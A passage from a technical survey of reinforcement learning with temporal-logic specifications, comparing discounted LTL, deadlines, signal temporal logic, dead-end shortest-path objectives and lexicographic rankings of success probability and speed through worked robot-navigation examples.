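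Suppose γ is 0.8, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and each step in a bad state carries a penalty of r. The total discounted penalty for being stuck forever is r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. With p = 0.1, the second action's expected penalty is half the first's, and any r above 0.16 produces the right choice. With p = 0.3, it is 1.5 times the first's, and no positive r produces the right choice.

The geometric formula gives the right answer because the process records whether the agent has entered a bad state and counts the first entry as failure. An ordinary automaton keeps the same record, so the example is a good argument for adding one, but it doesn't show that operators should expire.

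Each operator can have its own rate of expiry, so a designer can make one part of a task more urgent than another. However, *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* criticises the logic for having an unclear meaning when one operator contains another.

### Scores that fall with the wait

Discounted LTL has no clock. It gives each run a value between 0 and 1 that depends on how long the run takes. Almagor and colleagues let the designer choose any function that falls steadily towards 0, such as λⁿ or 1/(n + 1), and use discounted operators alongside ordinary ones. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* adapts the logic to reinforcement learning. It uses only λⁿ, with λ below 1, and discounts every operator:

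- F a has the value λⁿ if a first holds at step n, and 0 if it never holds.
- G a has the value 1 − λⁿ if a first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails.
- "Not" subtracts the value from 1, "or" takes the larger of two values and "and" takes the smaller.

At the fork, discounted F a gives each route the same average value as ordinary discounting with γ = λ. The DeepLTL objective of Jackermeier and Abate also agrees with discounted F for simple goals like this one. The function 1/(n + 1) falls much faster at first, making the road worth 0.091 and the shortcut 0.3, so the robot takes the shortcut.

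Almagor and colleagues developed the logic for checking hardware and software, and they score a system by its worst run, not its average run. The shortcut therefore scores 0, because one of its runs ends in a dead end. The road beats the detour for every λ, so this method ranks the routes at the fork correctly without tuning. But the worst-run score ignores how unlikely that run is, so if every route had even a tiny risk of failure, they would all score 0.

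Discounted LTL differs more from discounted rewards when the agent has to reach a goal repeatedly. With an ordinary G and a discounted F, the value of GF a is λ raised to the length of the longest wait. This value is above 0 exactly when a single bound covers every wait, which is the prompt requirement.

In the two-loop example, the safe action A never makes the agent wait more than one step, so it is worth 0.99 when λ = 0.99. The risky action B is worth α. The agent therefore chooses A unless α exceeds 0.99, whereas with ordinary discounted rewards it chooses B once α exceeds about 0.503. Even a safe loop that accepts only every ten steps is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. The agent is much less willing to gamble because frequent visits benefit it only by shortening its longest wait.

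In a random environment where the time between visits has no upper limit, a reliable robot will almost certainly have arbitrarily long waits during an endless run, so this version gives it a value of 0. Discounting G as well avoids the zero value because later waits then matter less. The change barely affects the two-loop example, where A is still worth about 0.99.

With discounting, a run that violates the original formula can also score higher than one that satisfies it. Under discounted FG a, a stay of m steps that begins at step n has value λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and the run receives the value of its best stay. If λ is 0.99 for both operators, a robot that arrives at step 10, stays for 200 steps and then leaves forever scores about 0.78, while one that arrives at step 100 and never leaves scores 0.37. A designer who needs the robot to stay should not discount both operators this heavily.

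### Equal and unequal discount factors

If every operator in a formula has the same discount factor λ, a reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the labels and gives a reward at each step. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* shows how to build one for any such formula.

For F a, the machine gives no reward until a holds, then 1 − λ at that step and every later one. If a first holds at step n, counting from 0, the discounted total is λⁿ(1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = λⁿ. For G a, the machine gives 1 − λ at each step until a fails and nothing from then on. If a first fails at step n, the discounted total is 1 − λⁿ. To negate a formula, the construction replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c.

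"Or" is harder because its value is the larger of two totals, and it may take a while to see which will be larger. The combined machine runs both parts and tracks the gap between their totals. After n steps, neither part can add more than λⁿ to its total, so once the gap is at least that large, the machine can drop the part that is behind. "Eventually" works like an endless "or" over all starting times, and the same rule leaves only finitely many to track.

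Standard learning algorithms can then maximise the discounted reward in the product process, and some finite-memory policy is optimal, though the memory can still be large. Suppose a robot starts in field a, can leave at any step and can never return. The formula G a ∧ F ¬a is a contradiction in plain LTL, but its discounted version has the value min(1 − λᵏ, λᵏ) if the robot leaves after k steps. The best value is about 0.5, which the robot gets by leaving after 69 steps when λ = 0.99 and after 693 when λ = 0.999. The robot has to count its steps to do this, so discounted LTL does not always avoid the counter.

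With different discount factors, even finite memory may not be enough. The paper's counterexample has three stages. The agent spends a random number of steps k₀ in the first, chooses how many steps k₁ to spend in the second, and then enters the third for good. The formula rewards a long stay in the second stage that begins early, and also an early arrival in the third. Its value is the smaller of

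λ₁ᵏ⁰(1 − λ₂ᵏ¹) and λ₂ᵏ⁰⁺ᵏ¹, with λ₁ below λ₂.

A longer stay raises the first expression and lowers the second, so the best k₁ makes them roughly equal. If λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the agent should stay about 127 steps when k₀ was 10 and about 203 steps when k₀ was 20. The best stay grows with k₀, which has no upper limit, so no finite memory is enough for every case.

The 2023 paper leaves open whether an algorithm can always compute the exact optimum when the factors differ. A nearly optimal policy needs only finite memory, because events far in the future change the value very little. With λ at most 0.99, runs that agree for the first 459 steps differ in value by less than 0.01. The proof uses this to construct a learning algorithm, but that algorithm stores the whole sequence of labels. With a single proposition, there are up to 2⁴⁵⁹ such sequences, too many for any computer to store.

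Almagor and colleagues found that checking a known system against an exponentially discounted formula is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL checking. The check decides whether the system's value reaches a given threshold. But if the logic can also average two values, for instance to balance speed against another quality, no algorithm can decide in general whether every run exceeds a given threshold.

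### What finite experience can guarantee

Writing time into an objective also affects whether a learner can guarantee good results. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any positive ε and δ, a learner can come within ε of the best value with probability at least 1 − δ after a limited number of samples. The limit may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

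Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps always decides it. "a within 100 steps" passes this test, while F a, G ¬b, GF a and FG a do not. The proof for F a returns to the agent from the background section, which has one action that leads to the goal with a small probability p and another that leads to a trap with the same probability. It adds a second environment in which the two actions are swapped:

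1. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because every choice that leads to the goal in one leads to the trap in the other. The best possible probability is 1 in both, so no policy can be within less than 1/2 of the best in both.
2. If the learner has seen neither rare transition, its data look the same in both environments. In at least one of them, it then chooses a bad policy at least half the time.
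3. The chance of seeing neither transition in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping the overall chance of failure below δ therefore requires N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this means about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times without settling the outcome, such as a robot staying out of field b, and build the two environments around it. The same bound then applies. When they tested existing learning algorithms, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy with 90% probability rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

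A deadline restores the guarantee because the learner loses little by missing the rarest transitions, although it gets no better at finding them. With p = 0.0001 and a deadline of 100 steps, even the best policy has about a 1% chance of reaching the goal in time, so a learner that picks the wrong action loses at most that much. Discounting with γ = 0.99 has the same effect, because the best policy is then worth about 0.01. If p is large enough to matter, the learner can expect to see the transition in a reasonable number of samples.

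*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* uses the same idea to prove its result about uniformly continuous objectives. The learner ignores everything after some step H, by which the value is nearly settled, and receives a single reward at that step, based on the history. A known algorithm for fixed-length tasks can then solve the resulting problem. The paper applies the result to reward machines, geometric LTL and the scheme with two discount factors that Bozkurt and colleagues introduced in 2019.

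The guarantee for the last of these is weak in practice, because with the discount factor of 0.99999 from the 2019 experiments, H has to be about 460,000 steps to keep the error below 1%. Eventual discounting has no such guarantee. For F a, its scaled value equals the satisfaction probability, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. A designer who gives delay no weight needs some other information about the environment, such as a lower bound on its transition probabilities.

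### Time windows in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) gives each operator an explicit time window and replaces true-or-false propositions with inequalities about measured quantities, such as a robot's distance from a wall. "Eventually a" with the window [0, 50] requires the robot to be in field a at some time between 0 and 50. A robustness score measures by how much a run meets or misses the requirement. In this example, the score could be how far inside the field the robot gets, and it would be negative if the robot never enters.

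This score does not reward speed within the window. A robot receives the same score whether it reaches a given depth in the field at time 10 or time 40. The score is also a poor guide for learning, because it depends on the whole run, and a learner often receives it only at the end.

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) make the reward more frequent by choosing a time for each subgoal. If a robot has to visit two regions by time 160, the program might schedule the first visit for time 35 and the second for time 120. A policy that receives this schedule as input learns to carry it out, with rewards for approaching and completing the current subgoal and penalties for entering forbidden regions. The program uses the learner's value estimates to sample promising schedules more often, but it also keeps trying random ones because early estimates can be wrong.

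Meng and colleagues tested TGPO in five simulated environments with ten tasks each. Its average success rate was 31.6% higher than that of the best competing method. Its advantage was small for a point moving on a plane, at 87.5% against 84.1%. TGPO succeeded 86.5% of the time with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, while most competitors stayed below 10% on both. The comparison favored the other methods, because they had ten attempts per starting position and kept the one with the best robustness score, while TGPO had only one attempt.

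In a further test on the moving point, with the same rewards, the success rate was 84.6% when the agent's input included both the time and a record of its progress, 47.5% with the time alone and 11.4% with neither. On longer tasks of up to 1,000 steps, TGPO still succeeded often, while the success rates of competing reinforcement learners fell sharply.

TGPO is a method for meeting time windows and has no reward term for finishing early. It does not handle "or" or requirements of the form "always eventually", and it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. The experiments used at most five scheduled times per task.

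Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, aim to cover all of signal temporal logic. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock that certain transitions reset. The automaton can track several requirements at once, each with its own clock reading. The agent's input includes the active automaton states and their clock readings instead of a long record of past observations. One clock reading can also replace the hundred or more counter states of a deadline automaton, although the learner then has to generalise across readings.

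The clock measures real time, and the time between observations may vary. So the requirement, unlike a fixed γ, keeps its meaning if a programmer halves the simulator's time step. In simulations of long tasks, the agents learned faster and met the specification more often than agents trained on robustness scores.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. At the fork, such a policy exists when the window is [0, 50], because an agent that takes the road is certain to arrive in time. When the window is [0, 5], the best option is the shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.9, so the guarantee does not apply.

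## Ranking probability above speed

A discount or a deadline combines speed and reliability into one number. A designer can instead rank reliability first and choose the fastest policy among those with the highest satisfaction probability, so that no gain in speed justifies a lower probability. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share their first.

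At the fork, this objective rules out the shortcut because the other two routes are certain to succeed, then ranks the 10-step road above the 100-step detour. Eventual discounting leaves the road and the detour tied, and ordinary discounting with γ = 0.95 ranks the shortcut first. Waiting now lowers a policy's rank too, because a robot that waits once before taking the road still arrives with certainty but needs 11 steps instead of 10.

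For a goal that need only be reached once in a finite environment, a high enough γ already ranks policies first by probability of success and then by speed. When γ is close to 1, a policy that succeeds with probability P, and whose successful runs take t steps on average, is worth about P × (1 − (1 − γ)t), so t affects the ranking only between policies with the same P. But the γ required depends on the environment, and Kazemi and colleagues warn that learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. These problems are a reason to look for a way to specify the ranking directly.

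### Why a cost per step is not enough

The obvious measure of speed is the number of steps the robot takes to arrive. Researchers in planning call minimising the expected number a stochastic shortest path problem, and the standard theory assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, examine what happens without that assumption. A run that enters a dead end never arrives, so even a tiny chance of such a run makes the expected number of steps infinite.

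This causes no problem at the fork, where the road costs 10, the detour 100 and the shortcut infinity. But suppose both safe routes are closed and the robot must choose between two risky ones that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Both cost infinity, so their costs don't distinguish them. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death.

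Many simulators make this worse by ending the run when the robot enters a dead end, because the penalty for elapsed time then stops growing. The shortcut carries a penalty of 2 whether it succeeds or fails, and the robot prefers it to the road.

A designer can keep the cost finite by capping the time of each run, averaging over only the successful runs, or giving a dead end a fixed penalty instead of counting its endless steps.

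| Route | Plain cost | Capped at 1,000 steps | Successful runs only | Penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shortcut | Infinite | 101.8 | 2 | 7 |

Used alone, the last two measures favor the shortcut. The capped measure doesn't, but only because its cap is high. A cap of 50 would lower the shortcut's value to 6.8, and the measure would then favor it too. All three measures favor the road when they are used only to break ties between probability-optimal policies.

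### A price for failure

With a failure penalty D, each percentage point of failure probability counts as D/100 steps. The robot prefers the road to the shortcut if 2 + 0.1D exceeds 10, so if D is above 80, and it prefers the detour to the shortcut if D is above 980. The penalty is easier to discuss than a discount factor, because anyone can ask how many extra steps it is worth taking to avoid a failure.

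Kolobov and colleagues describe a state whose only action costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is D + ε, which exceeds the dead-end penalty D even though the agent could still succeed. They therefore let the agent stop at a cost of D wherever the expected cost of continuing is D or more. This brings back impatience in another form. With D = 50 and only the detour open, the robot gives up at the fork, although it would certainly have reached the goal by continuing.

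A low penalty for failure can also favour a policy that is less reliable and slower when it succeeds. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) compares a safe route that always succeeds at a cost of 20 with a risky one that succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25 and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10, the risky route has an average cost of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19, which is lower than the safe route's 20 because its early failures bring down the average.

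Kolobov and colleagues state that when the penalty D is above some threshold, the best policies are exactly those of the two-level objective, with speed measured on successful runs. They are right about probability, since a large enough penalty outweighs any saving in steps, but the claim about speed is not true in general. Suppose two plans both succeed with probability 0.5. One takes its risk on the first step and then needs nine more, and the other takes seven safe steps and then its risk on the eighth. Successful runs take 10 steps under the early-risk plan and 8 under the late-risk plan, so the late-risk plan is faster. But the penalty method also counts the steps of failed runs. The expected steps plus the expected penalty come to 5.5 + 0.5D for the early-risk plan and 8 + 0.5D for the late-risk plan, so the early-risk plan ranks higher however large D is.

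Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, though they say a good value is usually easy to guess. They set D to 500 on 21 benchmark problems, and each time the resulting policy was also best under the two-level objective. Computing the policy this way was at least ten times faster than solving the two levels separately.

### Counting only the runs that succeed

Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same objective in the same year in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (2012). Among the policies most likely to reach the goal, it selects the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that reach it. In one of his examples, which allows negative costs, minimising expected cost alone selects a policy that succeeds 5% of the time over two that succeed 95% of the time. He also found that discounting the costs keeps them finite but does not reliably find the best policy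 under the two-level objective.

If the environment is known, the method of Kolobov and colleagues finds the best policy in three steps:

1. Compute P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s.
2. Keep only the actions that preserve this probability, and remove the dead ends.
3. Multiply the probability of each move from s to s′ by P\*(s′)/P\*(s), then minimise the expected cost with these new probabilities.

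The new probabilities describe only the runs that succeed. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two places, one where success is certain and one where it has probability 0.8. The overall probability of success is 0.9, and about 56% of successful runs (0.5/0.9) pass through the place where success is certain.

The last step also stops the robot from waiting forever. The second step allows waiting, because waiting preserves the probability of success, but each wait adds 1 to the expected cost.

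Averaging completion time over only the successful runs lets a policy improve its average by failing when it would be slow. Suppose a gate on the way to field a is open half the time. The trip takes 10 steps if the gate is open and 100 if the robot has to go around. A robot that always continues takes 55 steps on average. A robot that drives into a ditch whenever the gate is closed has an average of 10, because its slow runs no longer count. The two-level objective excludes this policy because it succeeds only half the time. Among policies with equal satisfaction probability, the effect is harmless, because failing on a slow run instead of a fast one means more early arrivals.

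The effect becomes a problem if the designer relaxes the first level. There is a good reason to relax it, because under strict ranking an agent will accept a route of ten million steps to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Roche and colleagues let the user set a minimum success probability and then minimise the average cost of successful runs. With a minimum of 0.5, driving into the ditch would be the best policy.

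Roche and colleagues' own example has the same feature. A patient action costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, and if it misses, the agent can try again. A gamble costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. An agent that only uses the patient action always succeeds, at an average cost of 50. If the required probability is 0.9, the agent can instead try the patient action up to 14 times and gamble if every attempt misses. It then succeeds about 91% of the time, and its successful runs cost about 36 on average. Because the agent gambles only after 14 misses, a failed gamble removes an expensive run from that average. This strategy requires the agent to remember how much it has spent, and Roche and colleagues prove that in some problems no policy without this memory is best.

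Trevizan et al., in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, avoid the side effect by still putting probability first but then minimising the expected cost over all runs, including failed ones. According to *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026), a failed run stops adding cost once the goal is out of reach. A very large D produces the same tie-breaker, which therefore selects the early-risk plan in the example above. This makes sense if a failing robot uses up fuel or time that someone needs. If only the arrival time matters, the average over successful runs is closer to what "fastest" means.

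*Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026), by the same group, gives a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee a requested success probability. On two benchmarks, this approach had a considerably lower cost than a method that ranks probability strictly first.

### Adding the formula's value to an ordinary reward

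These methods require a model of the environment, which a learner doesn't have. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) brought the two-level objective to learning with LTL. The formula defines the task, and an ordinary cost only ranks the policies that satisfy it. The method handles finite environments and needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

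To use neural networks and continuous environments, *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* combines the two levels in a single sum. Let R be a policy's expected discounted return from the ordinary reward, and let V be its value under eventual discounting. The agent maximises

R + λV,

where λ is a positive weight. If λ is large enough, no gain in R can make up for a loss in V, so R only decides between policies with the highest V.

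The theorem gives a sufficient size. Suppose the ordinary reward at each step lies between R_min and R_max, and every policy that misses the highest V misses it by more than ε. Then it is enough that

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

The proof compares the worst case for a policy with the highest V with the best case for any other policy. Their ordinary returns can differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), while their values of λV differ by more than λε. With a reward range of 1 and γ = 0.99, the ordinary returns differ by at most 100, so if the gap ε is 0.1, λ has to be above 100/0.1 = 1,000.

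A gap of 0.1 is very small here. With an eventual discount of 0.99, certain success is worth 100, so 0.1 corresponds to a tenth of a percentage point of satisfaction probability. At the fork, the safe routes are worth 100 and the shortcut 90, a gap of 10, and any λ above 10 is enough.

To make the robot prefer speed, the designer can add an ordinary reward of −1 for every step before arrival. The returns are then about −9.6 for the road, −63.4 for the detour and −11.8 for the shortcut, where the penalty continues in failed runs. The robot chooses the road at any λ. If the road is closed, it chooses the detour over the shortcut when 10λ exceeds 51.6, so λ = 10 is safe.

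The discount caps the time penalty for any run at 100. It no longer gives the agent a reason to risk failure, but it does affect what counts as fast. The agent prefers an equal chance of arriving after 1 step or 200 steps to arriving after 60 steps for certain, even though the gamble takes 100.5 steps on average.

### When the gap is unknown or zero

The gap ε is always positive if there are finitely many policies, since one of them must be second best. It can also be positive with infinitely many, as in the paper's example, where one policy always completes the task and all the others stay far from completing it.

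The assumption fails when policies can come ever closer to the highest V without reaching it. Suppose a robot can cross a ditch as slowly as it likes, and a crossing of n steps fails with probability 1/n. A slower crossing is always safer, so the two-level objective has no solution. With the step cost above and λ = 10, the sum R + λV still has a best policy, a 40-step crossing with a 2.5% risk. With λ = 1,000, there is always a slower crossing with a higher total, because the total step cost can never exceed 100 and the gain from reducing the risk further eventually outweighs the added step cost. Raising λ to protect the satisfaction probability has removed the robot's reason to hurry. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* acknowledges that a growing λ favours V at the expense of R.

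The gap is usually unknown to the learner, so the researchers treat λ as a setting to tune, for instance by raising it until the agent satisfies the formula often enough. They tested four values of λ with CyclER on the coloured-regions task, where small bonus regions provided the ordinary reward.

| λ | Accepting visits per run | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 69.6 |
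| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The agent ignored the formula when λ was 200 and followed it when λ was 300. Raising λ further changed little. In a separate comparison, an agent trained on both rewards collected 45.3 in bonuses and made 2.0 accepting visits, while one trained on the formula alone collected 27.4 and made 2.2 visits. So the ordinary reward helped the agent choose between ways of doing the task, though it may have slightly reduced the number of visits. None of the experiments used speed as the ordinary reward.

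Once the designer tunes λ, the strict ranking is lost and λ sets a trade-off between ordinary return and satisfaction probability, much as the penalty D does. With an eventual discount of 0.99, λ is how much ordinary return the agent will give up for one percentage point of satisfaction probability. The ranking is also only as accurate as eventual discounting, which can overrate policies that succeed many times before they fail.

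### Ranked goals and rewards for automata

In 2021, Hahn's group extended reinforcement learning to several automaton goals ranked by importance. The agent maximises the probability of the most important goal, then uses the next goal to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. The list can include deadlines to favour faster routes. If "reach field a" comes first and "reach field a within 50 steps" comes second, the robot at the fork rejects the shortcut because of the first goal and prefers the road to the detour because of the second. A route of 49 steps would still tie with the road unless the list also contained a tighter deadline.

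In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) replace the lower goals with a discounted reward. In their example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling wire blocks the direct path between two of them. The robot can go the long way round forever or try to repair the wire. Trying the repair disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise makes every later round shorter. With an ordinary reward for each round, the robot tries the repair. When the designer also marks the completion of a round as accepting and ranks acceptance above the reward, the robot learns to take the long way.

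A reward that competes with the goal can bring procrastination back. Suppose a robot with the task GF a earns 1 for every step at its charger and nothing for a step in field a. With γ = 0.99, a first visit at step n loses 0.99ⁿ in discounted reward. A later visit always loses less, but never visiting violates the formula, so no policy is optimal. Hahn and colleagues aim for policies within a chosen margin of the best value, and here such a policy may put off its first visit for hundreds of steps. A penalty for every step before arrival avoids this conflict by pushing the agent towards the goal.

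### Can a long-run average express hurry?

Kazemi and colleagues also rank a temporal goal first, but they rank the long-run average of an ordinary reward second. Their method covers absolute liveness specifications, which are goals that are still met if any finite delay is added at the start, such as F a, GF a and FG a. In an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, the highest probability of satisfying such a goal is either 0 or 1. If the goal is possible, many policies therefore tie at probability 1, and the method uses the average reward to choose between them.

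For a recurring goal, the average reward can measure speed, because more frequent visits earn more per step. When the average was the only objective, this made the agent impatient, but among policies certain to satisfy GF a, it only makes the agent prefer the shorter loop.

The long-run average reward cannot favour the faster route to a goal reached once, because a finite delay at the start leaves the average unchanged. With a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, the road averages 0.99 over the first 1,000 steps and the detour 0.90, but in the limit both average 1. No other bounded reward would help, since a delay of n steps changes the average over N steps by at most n/N times the range of the rewards, which tends to zero as N grows. The average therefore penalises waiting only if it lasts forever.

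Returning the robot to the fork after each arrival would make the goal recur. The robot would then arrive once every 10 steps by the road and once every 100 by the detour. But if the program also restarted failed runs, the shortcut would average 0.9 arrivals every two steps, more than either of the other routes, so the designer would still have to rank the satisfaction probability first. It is simpler to break ties with a total that still counts early steps, such as the discounted step cost.
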